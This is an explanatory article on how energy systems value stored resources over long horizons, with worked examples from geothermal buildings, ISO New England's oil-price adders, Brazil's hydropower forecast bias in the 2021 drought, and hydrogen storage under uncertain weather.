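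The same split can also handle lead times of hours. In Rotterdam's district heating network, hotter water can take five hours or more to reach distant customers. *Mitigating short-sightedness of MPC for district heating networks using dual dynamic programming* (Sibeijn, Khosravi and Keviczky, 2025) simulated a much smaller network with one heat source and two customers. When demand at the distant customer rose suddenly at a known time, a controller with a 20-minute window heated the water too late. With a rough plan added to cover 100 minutes in total, the controller met the demand without solving the full nonlinear problem over the whole period. The test used perfect forecasts, and the paper notes that it is unclear how to choose the flow speed that the rough plan assumes.

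A seasonal store needs a rough plan covering most of a year, but electricity prices are hard to predict that far ahead. Lago, Suryanarayana and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Control Strategies for Seasonal Thermal Energy Storage Systems with Market Interaction*, found no reliable existing method for year-ahead price forecasts. They developed one approach that generates possible year-long price series for a predictive controller and another that uses simulated prices to train a reinforcement-learning controller. In tests based on a real heat store, the predictive controller did better in the day-ahead market. The learned controller did better in the imbalance market, where decisions are due within seconds, and it can respond that quickly because it does its long-range calculation during training. If a heat exchanger breaks, however, the learned controller needs retraining, which can take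 days, while the predictive controller needs only a change to its model.

### A building that used up its ground heat

A ground-source heat pump collects heat from the soil through pipes in a group of boreholes, called a borefield. Heavy use can take months or years to noticeably change the soil's temperature, so a controller that plans a week ahead can act as if drawing heat now had no effect later.

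In *Long-term Optimal Control of Hybrid Ground Source Heat Pump Systems*, Cupeiro Figueroa and Helsen (2022) simulated the consequences over five years for a 1,200-square-metre building that needed much more heating than cooling. The building had a heat pump and a gas boiler for heating. For cooling, it could use a chiller or *passive cooling*, which pumps water through the boreholes and leaves the building's heat in the ground. The borefield was deliberately undersized.

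The controller had a one-week window and replanned every hour, with perfect weather forecasts. It minimised energy use while keeping the building between 21 and 25°C, with wider limits at night. The full-horizon benchmark optimised all five years at once. A third controller had the same one-week window plus a *shadow cost*, a term that estimates the building's energy use over the following year.

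| Energy use (kWh per square metre) | Full-horizon benchmark | One-week window | One-week window with shadow cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heat pump | 18.54 | 17.34 | 17.43 |
| Gas boiler | 9.28 | 17.26 | 13.33 |
| Passive cooling | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | **28.70** | **35.43** | **31.56** |
| Above the benchmark | – | 23.4% | 10.0% |

The short-sighted controller used the heat pump as much as it could, because the pump needed about a fifth as much energy as the boiler to supply the same heat. Each winter, the pump took more heat from the ground than was put back in summer. As the deficit built up, the boiler had to provide a larger share of the heating every year.

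The short-horizon controller made its main mistake in summer. Pumping as little cooling water as possible uses the least energy in a warm week, so the controller let the building stay at the upper comfort limit. The benchmark cooled the building to the lower limit, which stored more heat in the ground for the next winter. Over the simulation, the benchmark used only 0.05 kWh per square metre more than the short-horizon controller for passive cooling, and 7.98 kWh per square metre less for the boiler.

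The article describes the 23.4% as possible savings, but it is how much more energy the short-sighted controller used than the benchmark. As a share of that controller's own use, the possible saving is 19%. The benchmark may also look slightly better than it should, because its objective gives no value to heat left in the ground after the fifth year.

Cupeiro Figueroa, Cimmino and Helsen (2020), in *A methodology for long-term model predictive control of hybrid geothermal systems*, explain how to calculate the shadow cost. The controller plans the next week in detail and, in the same optimisation, makes a rough plan for the year after it, divided into three weekly blocks and eleven monthly ones:

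1. The designer supplies an estimate of how much heat the building will need in each block, from an earlier simulation or from past temperatures.
2. The optimiser divides that heat between the heat pump and the backup heater.
3. It works out the ground's temperature in each block from all the heat that has gone in or out, including the heat in this week's detailed plan.
4. The ground temperature determines how efficiently the heat pump can run and how much heat it can draw.
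5. The cost of running both heaters, summed over all the blocks, is the shadow cost.

Taking heat out of the ground this week therefore makes the later blocks more expensive, and putting heat in makes them cheaper. The designer doesn't have to choose a price for ground heat, whereas earlier controllers used a penalty on ground use that designers had to set by trial and error.

In the Leuven building, the shadow cost closed a little over half of the gap to the benchmark. Cupeiro Figueroa and Helsen give two reasons for the remaining gap. First, the estimate of heating needs came from the short-sighted controller's run, in which the building stayed warm through the summer and needed no heating just afterward. The new controller kept the building cooler, so it needed a few days of heating that the estimate had missed. Second, the new controller began passive cooling at the start of summer, while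 the benchmark waited until the middle of the season and pumped harder. Heat that enters the ground early has more time to spread into the surrounding soil, so less of it is probably useful in winter.

The 2020 study tested the method over ten simulated years in Denver's climate. This building had an electric backup heater, and in summer it could pump free heat into the ground from a source at 16°C. The short-sighted controller almost never did so, and its costs came to $33,309. Running the pump all summer reduced the cost to $31,623. The shadow cost reduced it to $30,090, 9.7% below the short-sighted controller, by putting in nearly as much heat as the all-summer rule with about a ninth of the pumping energy. The all-summer rule achieved about half of this saving without any long-range calculation.

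The shadow cost made computing time about 3.5 times as long. Errors in the estimated heating needs had little effect on its performance. When the estimate was about 10% too low, the ten-year cost rose only to $30,316. The short-sighted controller was the cheapest of the three in the first year, so a one-year trial would have favoured it.

The loss in the Leuven building is probably near the upper end for such systems. *Long-term sustainable operation of hybrid geothermal systems through optimal control* compares one-week control with a five-year optimum across several borefield sizes, ground imbalances and energy prices. Losses were up to 20%, and were largest where the borefield was too small and one heat source was much more expensive than the other. Both conditions held in Leuven, although the comparison there was in energy instead of money. If the borefield is large or the heat sources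 cost about the same, planning a week ahead may be enough.

### A price that rises with overuse

All these prices depend on some estimate of the future. For a cumulative cap, such as a yearly limit on a power plant's running hours, a designer can use a price based only on past use. The method, which engineers developed for communication networks, keeps a running account called a *virtual queue*:

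$$Q_{d+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; Q_d + h_d - a_d\bigr), \qquad \text{price on day } d = k\,Q_d .$$

Here $h_d$ is the number of hours the plant runs on day $d$, $a_d$ is that day's allowance, and $k$ sets how quickly the price rises. When the plant runs more than its allowance, the queue grows and the price of each further hour in the planner's objective rises. The price falls when the plant runs less. The discomfort balance that Shi and Jones used in an occupied home works similarly, but it changes the permitted temperature range instead of a price.

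The queue limits overuse without a forecast. If it starts at zero, total use can exceed the total allowance by at most the queue's final length. Over many years, a queue of a few hundred hours is a negligible share of the total. But a yearly permit is settled every December, and the plant may need most of its hours in one season.

Suppose a plant may run for at most 1,200 hours in a year of twelve 30-day months. It can run up to 10 hours a day and earns $20 an hour from January to October and $100 an hour in November and December. The best plan is to run it 10 hours a day in the last two months, for a total of 600 hours, and use the other 600 hours earlier, which earns $72,000 for the year.

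Now suppose the planner has a one-day window and a virtual queue with an even allowance of 100 hours a month, and the price rises by 50 cents for every hour in the queue. Within about a week, the queue reaches 40 hours and the price reaches $20, the same as the plant's earnings. From then on, the plant runs about one day in three, which keeps its use close to the allowance. By the end of October, it has used about 1,040 hours.

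In November, the value of running jumps to $100 an hour while the queue's price is still about $20, so the plant runs every day. It reaches the yearly cap after 16 days and stands idle for the rest of the winter. It earns about $36,800 for the year, half the best possible total. If the cap were not a hard limit, the price would keep rising until it reached $100 after about 24 days, by which time the plant would be 80 hours over its permit.

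Making the price rise faster wouldn't help, because it would only hold the plant more strictly to 100 hours a month. The problem is that the allowance is the same every month, even though an hour is more useful in December than in May. The price depends only on past use, so it can't rise in spring to save hours for a winter peak.

A seasonal allowance corrects this. With 60 hours a month through October and 300 hours a month in November and December, the plant uses about 640 hours before November. It can then run on 56 of the 60 winter days and earns about $68,800. The remaining loss comes from the first few days of the year, when the queue was empty and the price on running was close to zero.

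Starting the queue at 40 hours removes that loss too, and the plant earns the full $72,000. This sets the opening price at $20, which is the permit's true shadow price, since the plant would use one more permitted hour in an ordinary month. The designer can take both the seasonal allowance and the opening price from earlier years, and the queue corrects small errors in the price during the year.

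## How does a power market that clears one day ahead save fuel for the winter?

ISO New England, which runs the electricity grid in six US states, has put a daily price on stored oil since 2018. By 10 a.m. each day, power station owners submit the prices at which they are willing to run in each hour of the next day. The day-ahead market then selects the cheapest combination that meets demand. It covers only one day, but a power station's oil may have to last for weeks.

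ISO New England's *Energy Market Opportunity Costs for Oil and Dual-Fuel Resources* (2018), the memo that explains the pricing method, starts with a simple case. A one-megawatt plant has enough oil to generate one megawatt-hour. Electricity sells for more than the cost of the fuel in every hour until the next delivery, and the price is highest near the end. If the owner offers power at fuel cost, the market may use up the oil in the first hour, and the plant then has nothing to sell when the price is highest. The offer should therefore include the later profit the owner gives up by burning the oil now. This lost profit is the oil's shadow price, which the memo calls its *opportunity cost*.

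### The winter of 2017–18

New England normally gets about half its electricity from gas, but the pipelines mainly serve homes and businesses that need gas for heating. In a two-week cold spell that began around Christmas 2017, gas became more expensive than oil, so the market ran oil plants around the clock. *Cold Weather Operations* (Chadalavada, 2018), the grid operator's account of the event, reports that the plants were rapidly using up the whole season's oil. According to ISO New England's *ISO-NE is implementing near-term changes in both operations and markets* (2018), the region's oil tanks were 68% full at the start of the cold spell and about 19% full towards the end, with some nearly empty.

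An oil delivery could take a week or more, at least seven times the market's one-day window. The cold made deliveries even slower. Ice affected some oil terminals, a storm interrupted trucking, and owners who hadn't booked deliveries in advance had to join a waiting list.

Electricity prices rose only because gas was expensive, and they didn't reflect the value of saving oil for later in the cold spell. The operators had to save it by ordering some oil plants to postpone running, which ISO New England's *Power Systems Update* (2018) calls "posturing". Chadalavada put the payments for posturing at about $7.0 million.

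Owners could have saved oil themselves by raising their offers, and the rules already allowed them to include documented opportunity costs. But the grid operator, ISO New England, keeps a *reference price* for each plant, an estimate of its costs, and can reduce an offer that is too far above it when the owner has the power to push up prices. The *Winter 2026 Quarterly Markets Report* (2026), by ISO New England's internal market monitor, explains that the risk of having their offers reduced had kept owners from including the value of their remaining oil.

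### A daily price for the oil in the tank

The remedy was to calculate that value for each plant every day and add it to the reference price. The calculation finds the most profitable way for the plant to use its oil over the next seven days. In simplified form, it solves

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - w)\,q_t \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t \le Q .$$

Here $p_t$ is the forecast price of electricity in hour $t$, $w$ is the cost of replacing the oil burned for each megawatt-hour, $q_t$ is the plant's output, and $Q$ is how much electricity the plant can make from the oil in its tank. The shadow price of the tank limit is the *adder*, the amount the grid operator adds to the plant's reference price.

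The memo's first example is a plant that can produce 170 megawatts and has enough oil to generate 3,000 megawatt-hours. The next delivery is due in 48 hours, and replacing the oil costs $120 per megawatt-hour generated. The forecast price is above $120 in 16 of those hours. Running at full power in all 16 would use 16 × 170 = 2,720 megawatt-hours, leaving 280 when the delivery arrives. Having slightly less oil would therefore cost the owner nothing, so the adder is zero and the best offer is $120.

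In the second example, the same plant faces higher prices, and 20 hours are profitable. Running in all of them would take 3,400 megawatt-hours, more than the tank holds. The best plan is to run at full power in the 17 highest-priced hours and use the remaining 110 megawatt-hours in the eighteenth, when the price is $140.42. With one megawatt-hour less oil, the owner would cut output in that hour and lose $140.42 − $120 = $20.42. The adder is therefore $20.42, and the best offer is $140.42.

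At the memo's hourly prices, the adder is worth about $40,000 to the owner over the two days. If the owner offered at $120, without the adder, the plant would run in every profitable hour until it ran out of oil in hour 42, and it would miss hour 44, when electricity sells for about $359. The owner would earn about $504,000 instead of the $544,000 possible with the adder, because the plant had burned oil on the first day in hours when the price was only $15 to $20 above cost.

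The adder changes as the plant uses its oil and as the forecast changes. In the second example, it rises to $22.15 after hour 16, when the owner can no longer save oil by cutting output in that hour. In another example from the memo, a new forecast halfway through shows far fewer profitable hours ahead, so the adder falls to zero.

Many plants in New England can burn either oil or gas, and the adder for these plants depends on the difference in cost between the two fuels. In the memo's example, a one-megawatt plant has enough oil for two of the next three hours.

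| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price of electricity ($/MWh) | 140 | 160 | 130 |
| Cost of running on oil ($/MWh) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Cost of running on gas ($/MWh) | 123 | 135 | 125 |

The plant makes a total profit of $67 if it burns gas in hour 1, when gas costs only $3 more than oil, and saves the oil for hours 2 and 3. If it instead burned oil in hours 1 and 2, when oil earns the most, and gas in hour 3, its profit would be $65. With one megawatt-hour less oil, the plant would switch to gas in hour 3 at an extra cost of $5, so the adder is $5. The plant then offers oil power at $125 and gas power at $123 in hour 1, and the market selects gas.

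### What a seven-day price leaves out

The grid operator gives each owner the estimate before the market closes and encourages them to use it, but doesn't change anyone's offer. The adder only makes it safer to ask for a higher price, so an owner can still offer at fuel cost and run out of oil.

Seven days is also short compared with a winter. The formula values any oil left at the end at its replacement cost, as if the owner could always refill the tank or sell the oil at that price. This terminal value does not account for scarcity after the seventh day.

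Suppose the 170-megawatt plant has 3,000 megawatt-hours of oil, no delivery due for three weeks and two profitable hours a day. It would use 340 megawatt-hours a day, or 2,380 in a week. The tank holds enough for that week, so the adder is zero, even though three weeks of running would take 7,140. After two days, the tank is down to 2,320 megawatt-hours and the adder becomes positive. By then, the plant has burned more than a fifth of its oil with no adder. At the same rate, the rest would last less than seven days, and a new delivery might take longer than that to arrive.

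Recalculating every day limits the damage, because the adder becomes positive before the tank is empty. The adder can help a plant stretch its last week of oil, but it can't give the owner a reason in early December to save oil for February.

The 2018 memo also describes a planned second phase that would cover energy limits of any kind, including annual emissions limits, permits and seasonal river flows, over periods of up to a year. *Discussion of the ISO's Draft 2019 Annual Work Plan* (Chadalavada, 2018) scheduled work on it for 2019. The "Phase 2" that ISO New England introduced on 3 December 2019 was much smaller. It added a calculation for the real-time market, which handles changes on the day itself, and began reporting the cost of Massachusetts carbon limits separately (ISO New England, 2020). The market monitor's July 2026 report still describes a seven-day calculation for oil. ISO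 New England apparently never built the year-long version, though it doesn't seem to have announced dropping the plan.

The grid operator also considered a market that would schedule several days at once, including the use of stored fuel, and a separate auction before each winter to pay owners for arranging extra supplies (ISO New England, 2019). In 2020, it proposed new energy and reserve services bought one day ahead (ISO New England, 2020). In 2026, the main market still cleared one day at a time.

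### A forecast three weeks long

The other change in 2018 was a forecast of the region's energy supplies for the next 21 days. ISO New England's *A primer on ISO-NE’s 21-day forecast for New England’s energy supplies* says the forecast covers 21 days mainly because of the time needed to arrange fuel deliveries. Three weeks is normally enough for an owner to order and receive oil. The primer also gives as a reason that weather forecasts are most accurate within three weeks. Day-by-day forecasts, however, are usually weak by the third week.

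The forecast combines expected weather and demand with planned outages and a survey of the fuel at each power station. For every hour, it compares the available supply with demand plus the reserves needed for emergencies. The grid operator publishes it weekly from December to March and every two weeks for the rest of the year, or more often when supplies are tight.

The grid operator declares an *Energy Alert* if it forecasts a serious shortage 6 to 21 days ahead, when there may still be time to bring in fuel, and an *Energy Emergency* if it forecasts one within the next five days. A small expected shortage triggers neither, even if the operator expects to take the first steps of its shortage procedure. At the most severe level, the operator expects to cut off some customers in a controlled way to protect the rest of the grid.

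Neither declaration changes how the day-ahead market chooses plants. The forecast helps by giving plant owners time to order fuel or reschedule maintenance. In the winter of 2017–18, few people outside the grid operator knew how low the fuel tanks were.

### Mild winters and a hard one

For several years the adders were hardly needed. Oil was New England's largest source of electricity on three days in December 2022, then not again until January 2026 (Micek and Mirza, 2026, *Oil generation tops ISO New England fuel mix*). In the winter of 2023–24, every adder was zero because stocks were ample and oil was expensive compared with gas. ISO New England's *Winter 2025 Quarterly Markets Report* (2025) found that ten generators had a positive adder at some point in the following winter, but that the adders probably had no effect on electricity prices. Most of the oil plants that included one in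 their offers would have been too expensive to run anyway.

During those two winters, the grid operator also paid owners directly for keeping fuel in storage. The payments covered fuel for up to 72 hours of running and cost about $78 million each winter. Oil stocks at the start of the second winter were 10% higher than before the programme. But owners replaced only 56% of the oil they burned that winter, compared with 112% in the winter before the programme began. The market monitor concluded that the payments probably hadn't made supplies much more secure and recommended against continuing them.

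The payments had ended by the next winter, which began with less oil in storage. The monitor attributes about half the drop to the retirement of a large generator and lower stocks at one large station, and the other half to lower stocks at eight other stations. It is not clear whether the end of the payments contributed.

From 23 January to 10 February 2026, New England had its longest run of freezing days since 2015. Gas again became more expensive than oil, and oil plants averaged about 4,000 megawatts of output for more than two weeks.

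| | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generators with a positive adder at some point | 10 | 88 |
| Days with at least one positive adder | 28 | 53 |
| Oil's share of electricity supply | 2% | 6% |
| Lowest reported oil stock (gigawatt-hours of electricity) | 1,350 | 700 |
| Estimated oil deliveries (gigawatt-hours of electricity) | 400 | 1,800 |

The adders reached $460 per megawatt-hour in the day-ahead market and more than $180 in the real-time market. The monitor estimates that owners' responses saved enough oil over the winter to generate 433 gigawatt-hours, more than half of it around the cold spell. About 80% of the saving came from efficient dual-fuel plants switching from oil to gas, as in the memo's three-hour example. Unlike in 2018, the operators didn't have to order any plant to save oil.

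This is good evidence that the adders changed what plants burned, but they weren't enough on their own. The 700 gigawatt-hours reported on 2 February would have lasted about a week at the cold spell's average burn rate, or four days at the busiest day's rate. Deliveries over the winter were about four times as large as the estimated saving. On 3 February, ISO New England said in *ISO-NE provides update on cold weather operations* (2026) that its projections of improvement depended on expected deliveries arriving.

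The 21-day forecast may have helped with those deliveries. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) says that the operator published the forecast daily during the cold spell and that plant owners responded by securing fuel. But high electricity prices also gave owners a strong reason to refill, and nobody has measured how much of the extra oil was due to the forecast. Deliveries of liquefied natural gas roughly doubled from the winter before, which made it easier for plants to switch away from oil.

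Electricity prices were high despite the oil savings. Micek and Mirza reported that the day-ahead price for peak hours reached a record $660.37 per megawatt-hour on 27 January. Gas prices in New England also set a record that day, at about seven times their winter average. Day-ahead prices were well above real-time prices from 26 to 29 January, mainly because imports arrived that the day-ahead market hadn't scheduled. High adders can also raise the market price, which is partly their purpose, since the price should reflect when oil is scarce.

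Emissions limits were also a constraint, as they had been in 2018. On 25 January, ISO New England obtained a federal order that allowed power plants to exceed emissions and other permit limits until 14 February. The order covered 57 generating resources, with about 39% of the region's winter capacity, and 26 of them reported exceeding a limit. ISO New England doesn't say how many of the limits they exceeded were cumulative limits, which the unbuilt year-long calculation could have priced, and how many restricted emissions at any one time.

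## What happens when the long-range estimate is wrong?

A long planning horizon doesn't help much if its forecasts are wrong in the same direction year after year. Brazil values the water in its reservoirs with a plan that covers 60 months, whereas New England's plan for valuing stored oil covers seven days. Brazil's plan is long enough to include several dry seasons, yet the country entered the 2021 dry season with worryingly low reservoirs.

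### From five years ahead to tomorrow

Hydropower supplied 61.4% of Brazil's electricity in 2024, according to Brigatto, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts*. The grid operator decides how much water to use with a chain of three programs:

1. NEWAVE plans 60 months ahead. It treats all the reservoirs in a region as one large store, generates 2,000 possible sequences of river flow, and uses stochastic dual dynamic programming to estimate the later cost of ending each month with more or less water.
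2. DECOMP connects this long plan to the coming weeks.
3. DESSEM schedules every power station for the next day. It receives the future-cost function from the other two programs and uses it as a terminal value.

The slope of that function is the water value, and DESSEM has no other information about next year's rain.

NEWAVE's river flows come from a statistical model called PAR(p), which engineers have used with few changes for more than three decades. In its simplest form, it forecasts

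$$z_{t+1} = \phi\, z_t + \text{random error},$$

where $z_t$ is how far this month's flow is from normal for the time of year, in standard deviations, and $\phi$ sets how much of the difference carries over to next month. The official version uses several past months and separate coefficients for each calendar month. "Normal" comes from records that begin in 1931.

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.6 and this month's flow is two standard deviations below normal. The forecast for next month is 1.2 below, and the forecast for six months ahead is only 0.09 below. The model therefore forecasts a return to normal after every dry spell. These forecasts work well if the climate and the use of the rivers stay the same, but not if the rivers are in long-term decline.

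### Fourteen years of forecasts

Brigatto and colleagues tested the official forecasts by running NEWAVE for every month from January 2011 to September 2024, using only the flows observed up to that point. They averaged the 2,000 sequences from each run and compared the result with the flows later observed. They measured flow as the electricity the water could generate if it passed through every turbine downstream. One average gigawatt is the energy produced by a constant output of one gigawatt.

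| Months ahead | Southeast: forecast too high by (average GW) | Northeast: forecast too high by (average GW) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 3.83 | 1.66 |
| 12 | 5.39 | 2.32 |
| 24 | 6.73 | 3.17 |

In the Southeast, the excess was more than 15% of the actual flow at 12 months and more than 20% at 24 months. In the Northeast, it was more than 100% at 24 months.

Reservoirs can smooth out errors that alternate between too high and too low, but these errors accumulated. Over a two-year forecast, the Southeast's excess added up to about 110 gigawatt-months. Brazil uses about 80 gigawatts on average, so the missing water was equivalent to roughly six weeks of the country's electricity use.

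Replanning every month didn't correct the error, because each new forecast started from the latest low flow and then rose back towards the old normal.

The figures in the table are for a newer version of the model, PAR(p)-A, which Brazil adopted after the 2021 drought. It adds the average flow of the past 12 months, so its forecasts return to normal more slowly. It was hardly less biased than the older version in the Southeast but did somewhat better in the Northeast.

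### How optimism drains a reservoir

A small invented example shows what this does to the water value. Suppose a megawatt-hour of water kept until next year will replace gas power costing R$200 (200 Brazilian reais) if the year is normal, and emergency power costing R$1,000 if there is a drought. With a 20% chance of drought, the water is worth

$$0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = \text{R\$}360.$$

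If the forecasts put the chance of drought at only 5%, the same water appears to be worth R$240. The software would run a gas plant that costs R$300 today if it valued the water at R$360, but at R$240 it leaves the plant idle and releases the water. It makes the same choice every month until the reservoir is low, and when the drought arrives the operator must pay R$1,000.

Running the gas plant before a normal year wastes R$100, or R$300 if the reservoir later overflows and the saved water is lost. Leaving it idle before a drought costs R$700. LAMPS PUC-Rio's *Reflexões sobre a governança dos modelos do setor elétrico e seus dados*, an essay by Alexandre Street, who co-wrote the bias study, makes the same point about Brazil, where too much caution means some unnecessary gas and spilled water, but too little can mean months of shortage.

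Like the river forecasts, NEWAVE's omission of most of the transmission network makes its estimates too optimistic, because power can flow between places more easily in its simulated future than it really can. Street describes a case study with Brazilian data in which planning without the network and then operating with it led to emptier reservoirs and higher, more volatile prices. Including the network in the long-range plan brought both back to safe levels.

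### The drought of 2021

Brazil's power sector monitoring committee found that river flows from September 2020 to May 2021 were the worst on record for those months, according to *Condições de operação de reservatórios do Sistema Interligado Nacional (SIN)* (Lima, Pena and Morais, 2024), a review for ANA, the country's water regulator. Rainfall had been below average for 22 years in the Paraná basin, which has most of Brazil's hydropower capacity.

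The grid operator had stopped relying on the official schedule well before the crisis peaked. In *Causas da crise hídrica no Brasil*, Castro and Brandão calculate that the operator ran thermal plants 57% more than the official model indicated from October 2020 to March 2021. Without that, the reservoirs would have been even lower. The operator had done something similar in October 2012, when it ordered every thermal plant in the country to run at full power.

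*Out-of-merit* dispatch means running plants that cost more than the official price of electricity. Consumers pay the difference, which came to more than R$19 billion in 2021. Brigatto and colleagues say that the official models had often delayed preventive use of thermal plants, even when the system clearly needed them. By the second half of 2021, the operator was using plants that cost more than R$1,000 per megawatt-hour. Street argues that a more realistic view of the future would have led to cheaper gas plants running earlier and more steadily.

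The R$19 billion can't all be attributed to the forecast bias, because Brazil would have needed a lot of thermal power in such a dry year even with perfect forecasts. Some of the expense would then have moved into the official price, because the software would have scheduled those plants itself.

The bias study provides strong evidence about the forecasts, but it does not measure how much extra water Brazil used because of the bias, or how much of the 2021 crisis would have happened anyway. Measuring these would require rerunning the dispatch of earlier years with better forecasts, and Brigatto and colleagues had no open-source copy of the dispatch software. Their argument that optimistic forecasts contributed to the crisis follows from how water values work, but nobody has quantified the contribution.

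Castro and Brandão offer two explanations that don't depend on river forecasts. They simulated the system hour by hour and got less electricity from the same water and wind than a simplified model did. The official model therefore overstates what the power stations can produce and understates the risk of shortage. They also argue that the official model does little to protect reservoirs when the country has spare generating capacity, because it assumes the reservoirs will be easy to refill. Brazil had plenty of spare capacity on paper, since its generating capacity grew by 43% between 2011 and 2020 and its electricity consumption by only 19%.

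The water regulator, ANA, blames decisions made during the crisis. In June 2021, the federal government set up an emergency committee with power over reservoir levels. On 31 August, the committee ordered operators to draw reservoirs down to their physical limits if necessary, overriding a 15% minimum that ANA had set for Furnas, a large reservoir on the Grande river. Furnas fell to 13.6% in early October.

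ANA's own simulations suggest that this made little difference to storage. If operators had kept to the minimum, Furnas would have held 22.8% at the end of November instead of 21.4%. At Sobradinho, in the Northeast, following ANA's rules would have added 1.7 percentage points. The orders did more harm to shipping, since low water at another reservoir closed the Tietê–Paraná waterway. They can't have caused the low storage in May, because the committee didn't exist yet. The record drought and several years of optimistic planning are more likely causes, though the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

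### What Brazil has changed

Besides adopting the PAR(p)-A model, Brazil has changed how it supervises its planning software. In March 2024, the National Council for Energy Policy approved guidelines meant to make data and models consistent across the energy ministry, the planning agency, the grid operator and the market operator. This could make errors easier to find, but if all four bodies use the same biased forecast, they will all make the same mistake.

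ANA took a different approach. From December 2021 to April 2022, it capped or recommended caps on outflows from the main reservoirs so that they could refill. Furnas rose from 22% to 85%, its highest level in ten years, whereas the grid operator had projected 54% without the caps. Sobradinho filled completely, against a projection of 26%. Lima and colleagues credit the caps with these gains, but the projections were made in November 2021, so some of the difference probably came from unpredicted rain.

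The São Francisco river's permanent operating rules limit releases according to how much water is in the Sobradinho reservoir now, so an optimistic forecast can't loosen the limits. When Sobradinho is more than 60% full, there is no upper limit on its average monthly releases. Between 20% and 60%, a safety curve sets the limit, and below 20% the next large control point downstream may release no more than 900 cubic metres a second. Permanent rules for the Grande and Paranaíba rivers came into force later, in December 2024.

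A government can still override a standing limit on reservoir releases. In October 2021, when the Sobradinho reservoir was less than 40% full, the emergency committee allowed average releases of up to 2,500 cubic metres a second, when the standing rule would have allowed 1,000.

### Saving for a winter that may not come

A planner with an unbiased forecast still doesn't know which year will be bad. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, a 2025 study by Felix Schmidt, measures how much this uncertainty matters. Schmidt designs emission-free energy systems for Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2050, each with wind power, solar power and underground hydrogen storage.

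One version of the model schedules the hydrogen store using the weather for the whole year. The other uses only the current month's weather, and values the hydrogen left at the end of the month with a future-cost function like Brazil's. Schmidt estimated that function from artificial years, built by drawing each calendar month at random from 35 years of weather data. Both versions must choose a single set of equipment for all 35 years, so the comparison isolates the effect of not knowing future weather.

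With limited foresight, the hydrogen store fills up every autumn as a hedge, whereas with perfect foresight it would be full only when the largest shortage of all was coming. In the British system, the average level under limited foresight is close to full by October and stays there until the turn of the year. In most years some of that hydrogen turns out to be unnecessary, but storing it was still the right decision given what anyone could have known in October.

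Stockpiling also changes what the system should build. Solar power varies much less from year to year than wind power, so it fills a store more reliably before winter.

| Country | Extra solar capacity with limited foresight |
|---|---:|
| Spain | 7.4% |
| Germany | 12.8% |
| United Kingdom | 25.4% |

The British system also has 20% less onshore wind. The hydrogen stores change much less in size, by about a tenth in Germany and the United Kingdom, so the main difference is in how the system uses the stores.

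The full-horizon benchmark assumes perfect knowledge, so its planner never has to prepare for a winter that doesn't happen. Part of the gap between a real controller and the benchmark therefore comes from uncertainty, and lengthening the planning window would not remove that part.

The price on stored hydrogen in the study comes from rare events. One megawatt-hour of hydrogen makes 0.4 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the study puts the cost of cutting customers off at €100,000 per megawatt-hour, so a megawatt-hour of hydrogen that prevents a power cut is worth €40,000. A 0.3% chance of needing it is worth €120 by itself. A price based on an average winter, with no power cuts, would leave out this value. In the Brazilian example, planning for a normal year would value the water at R$200, even lower than the R$240 from the optimistic forecast.

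As at the depot, the right price depends on the date and the stock. In this case, both matter because they affect the chance of a shortage. At the end of August, with the German store 80% full, hydrogen is worth €127 per megawatt-hour. With the same amount in store, it would be worth less in March, when most of the winter is over.

How much to stockpile also depends on the alternatives to stored hydrogen. When Schmidt allowed unlimited hydrogen imports at €250 per megawatt-hour, shortages were no longer disastrous and most of the stockpiling disappeared. The 25% figure comes from the case with no imports, no power lines to other countries and no conventional backup, so it is probably high for a real system. But no forecaster can predict the weather perfectly for a month, as the model assumes, and Schmidt expects shorter foresight to strengthen the effect. The model also gives no value to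 hydrogen above its end-of-June target, so it starts stockpiling for the next winter later than it should.

Considering many possible futures protects a planner only if the bad ones appear about as often as they should. Brazil's software already averages over 2,000 sequences, including dry ones, but their average is too high, which probably makes severe droughts too rare among them. Schmidt's model could fail in the same way if the weather of 2050 differs from that of 1982 to 2017.

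### Can machine learning provide a better estimate?

Brigatto and colleagues compared the official model with several alternatives over the same period. The table shows each model's average error, summed over a two-year forecast. XGBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, Prophet fits a trend and a seasonal pattern, and Chronos is a neural network trained in advance on many kinds of time series.

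| Forecasting method | Southeast: total excess (gigawatt-months) | Northeast: total excess (gigawatt-months) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Official PAR(p)-A model | 110.1 | 49.0 |
| XGBoost | 51.8 | 3.8 |
| Prophet | 75.9 | −1.0 |
| Chronos | 89.5 | −2.0 |
| Official model, with old records rescaled to recent flows | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| Same month of the previous year | 35.2 | 5.3 |

All three newer methods were less biased than the official model, but in the Southeast none did as well as copying last year's flow or rescaling the old records. Those two methods respond strongly to recent years, which were dry, and would probably be too pessimistic if the rain came back. A method with low bias can also be inaccurate. Last year's flow is a poor guide to any particular month, even if the errors mostly cancel.

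Brazil can't simply put a neural network into NEWAVE, because stochastic dual dynamic programming requires future costs to be convex, and a nonlinear forecasting model can break that condition. The rescaled version of the official model mostly avoids this problem because it keeps the same linear form.

Forecasts a few weeks ahead are more developed. On 31 March 2026, the US Geological Survey (USGS) launched River DroughtCast, which uses machine learning to forecast low river flows up to 13 weeks ahead at more than 3,000 sites. USGS's *New AI tool forecasts drought 90 days ahead nationwide* (2026) gives the tool's success rate for severe or extreme drought as about 75% in the first week and 55% by week 13.

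The research behind the tool shows how hard it is to predict a drought before it starts. *Machine learning generated streamflow drought forecasts for the conterminous United States (CONUS)* (Hammond, Goodling and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's models with a simple rule that assumes the river will stay as it is. For severe drought, the best model typically beat this rule only in forecasts one and two weeks ahead. The rule does well because droughts tend to last, but it can never predict that one will begin. The best model correctly predicted about 22% of the droughts that began within its 13-week window.

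At longer range, the machine-learning models predicted drought less and less often, and their forecasts drifted towards normal flow. The error in Brazil was in the same direction, though it came from a very different kind of model. A forecast designed to minimise average error tends to move towards normal as information runs out. That is reasonable for a single best guess, but a planner who treats it as the only possible outcome will save too little water.

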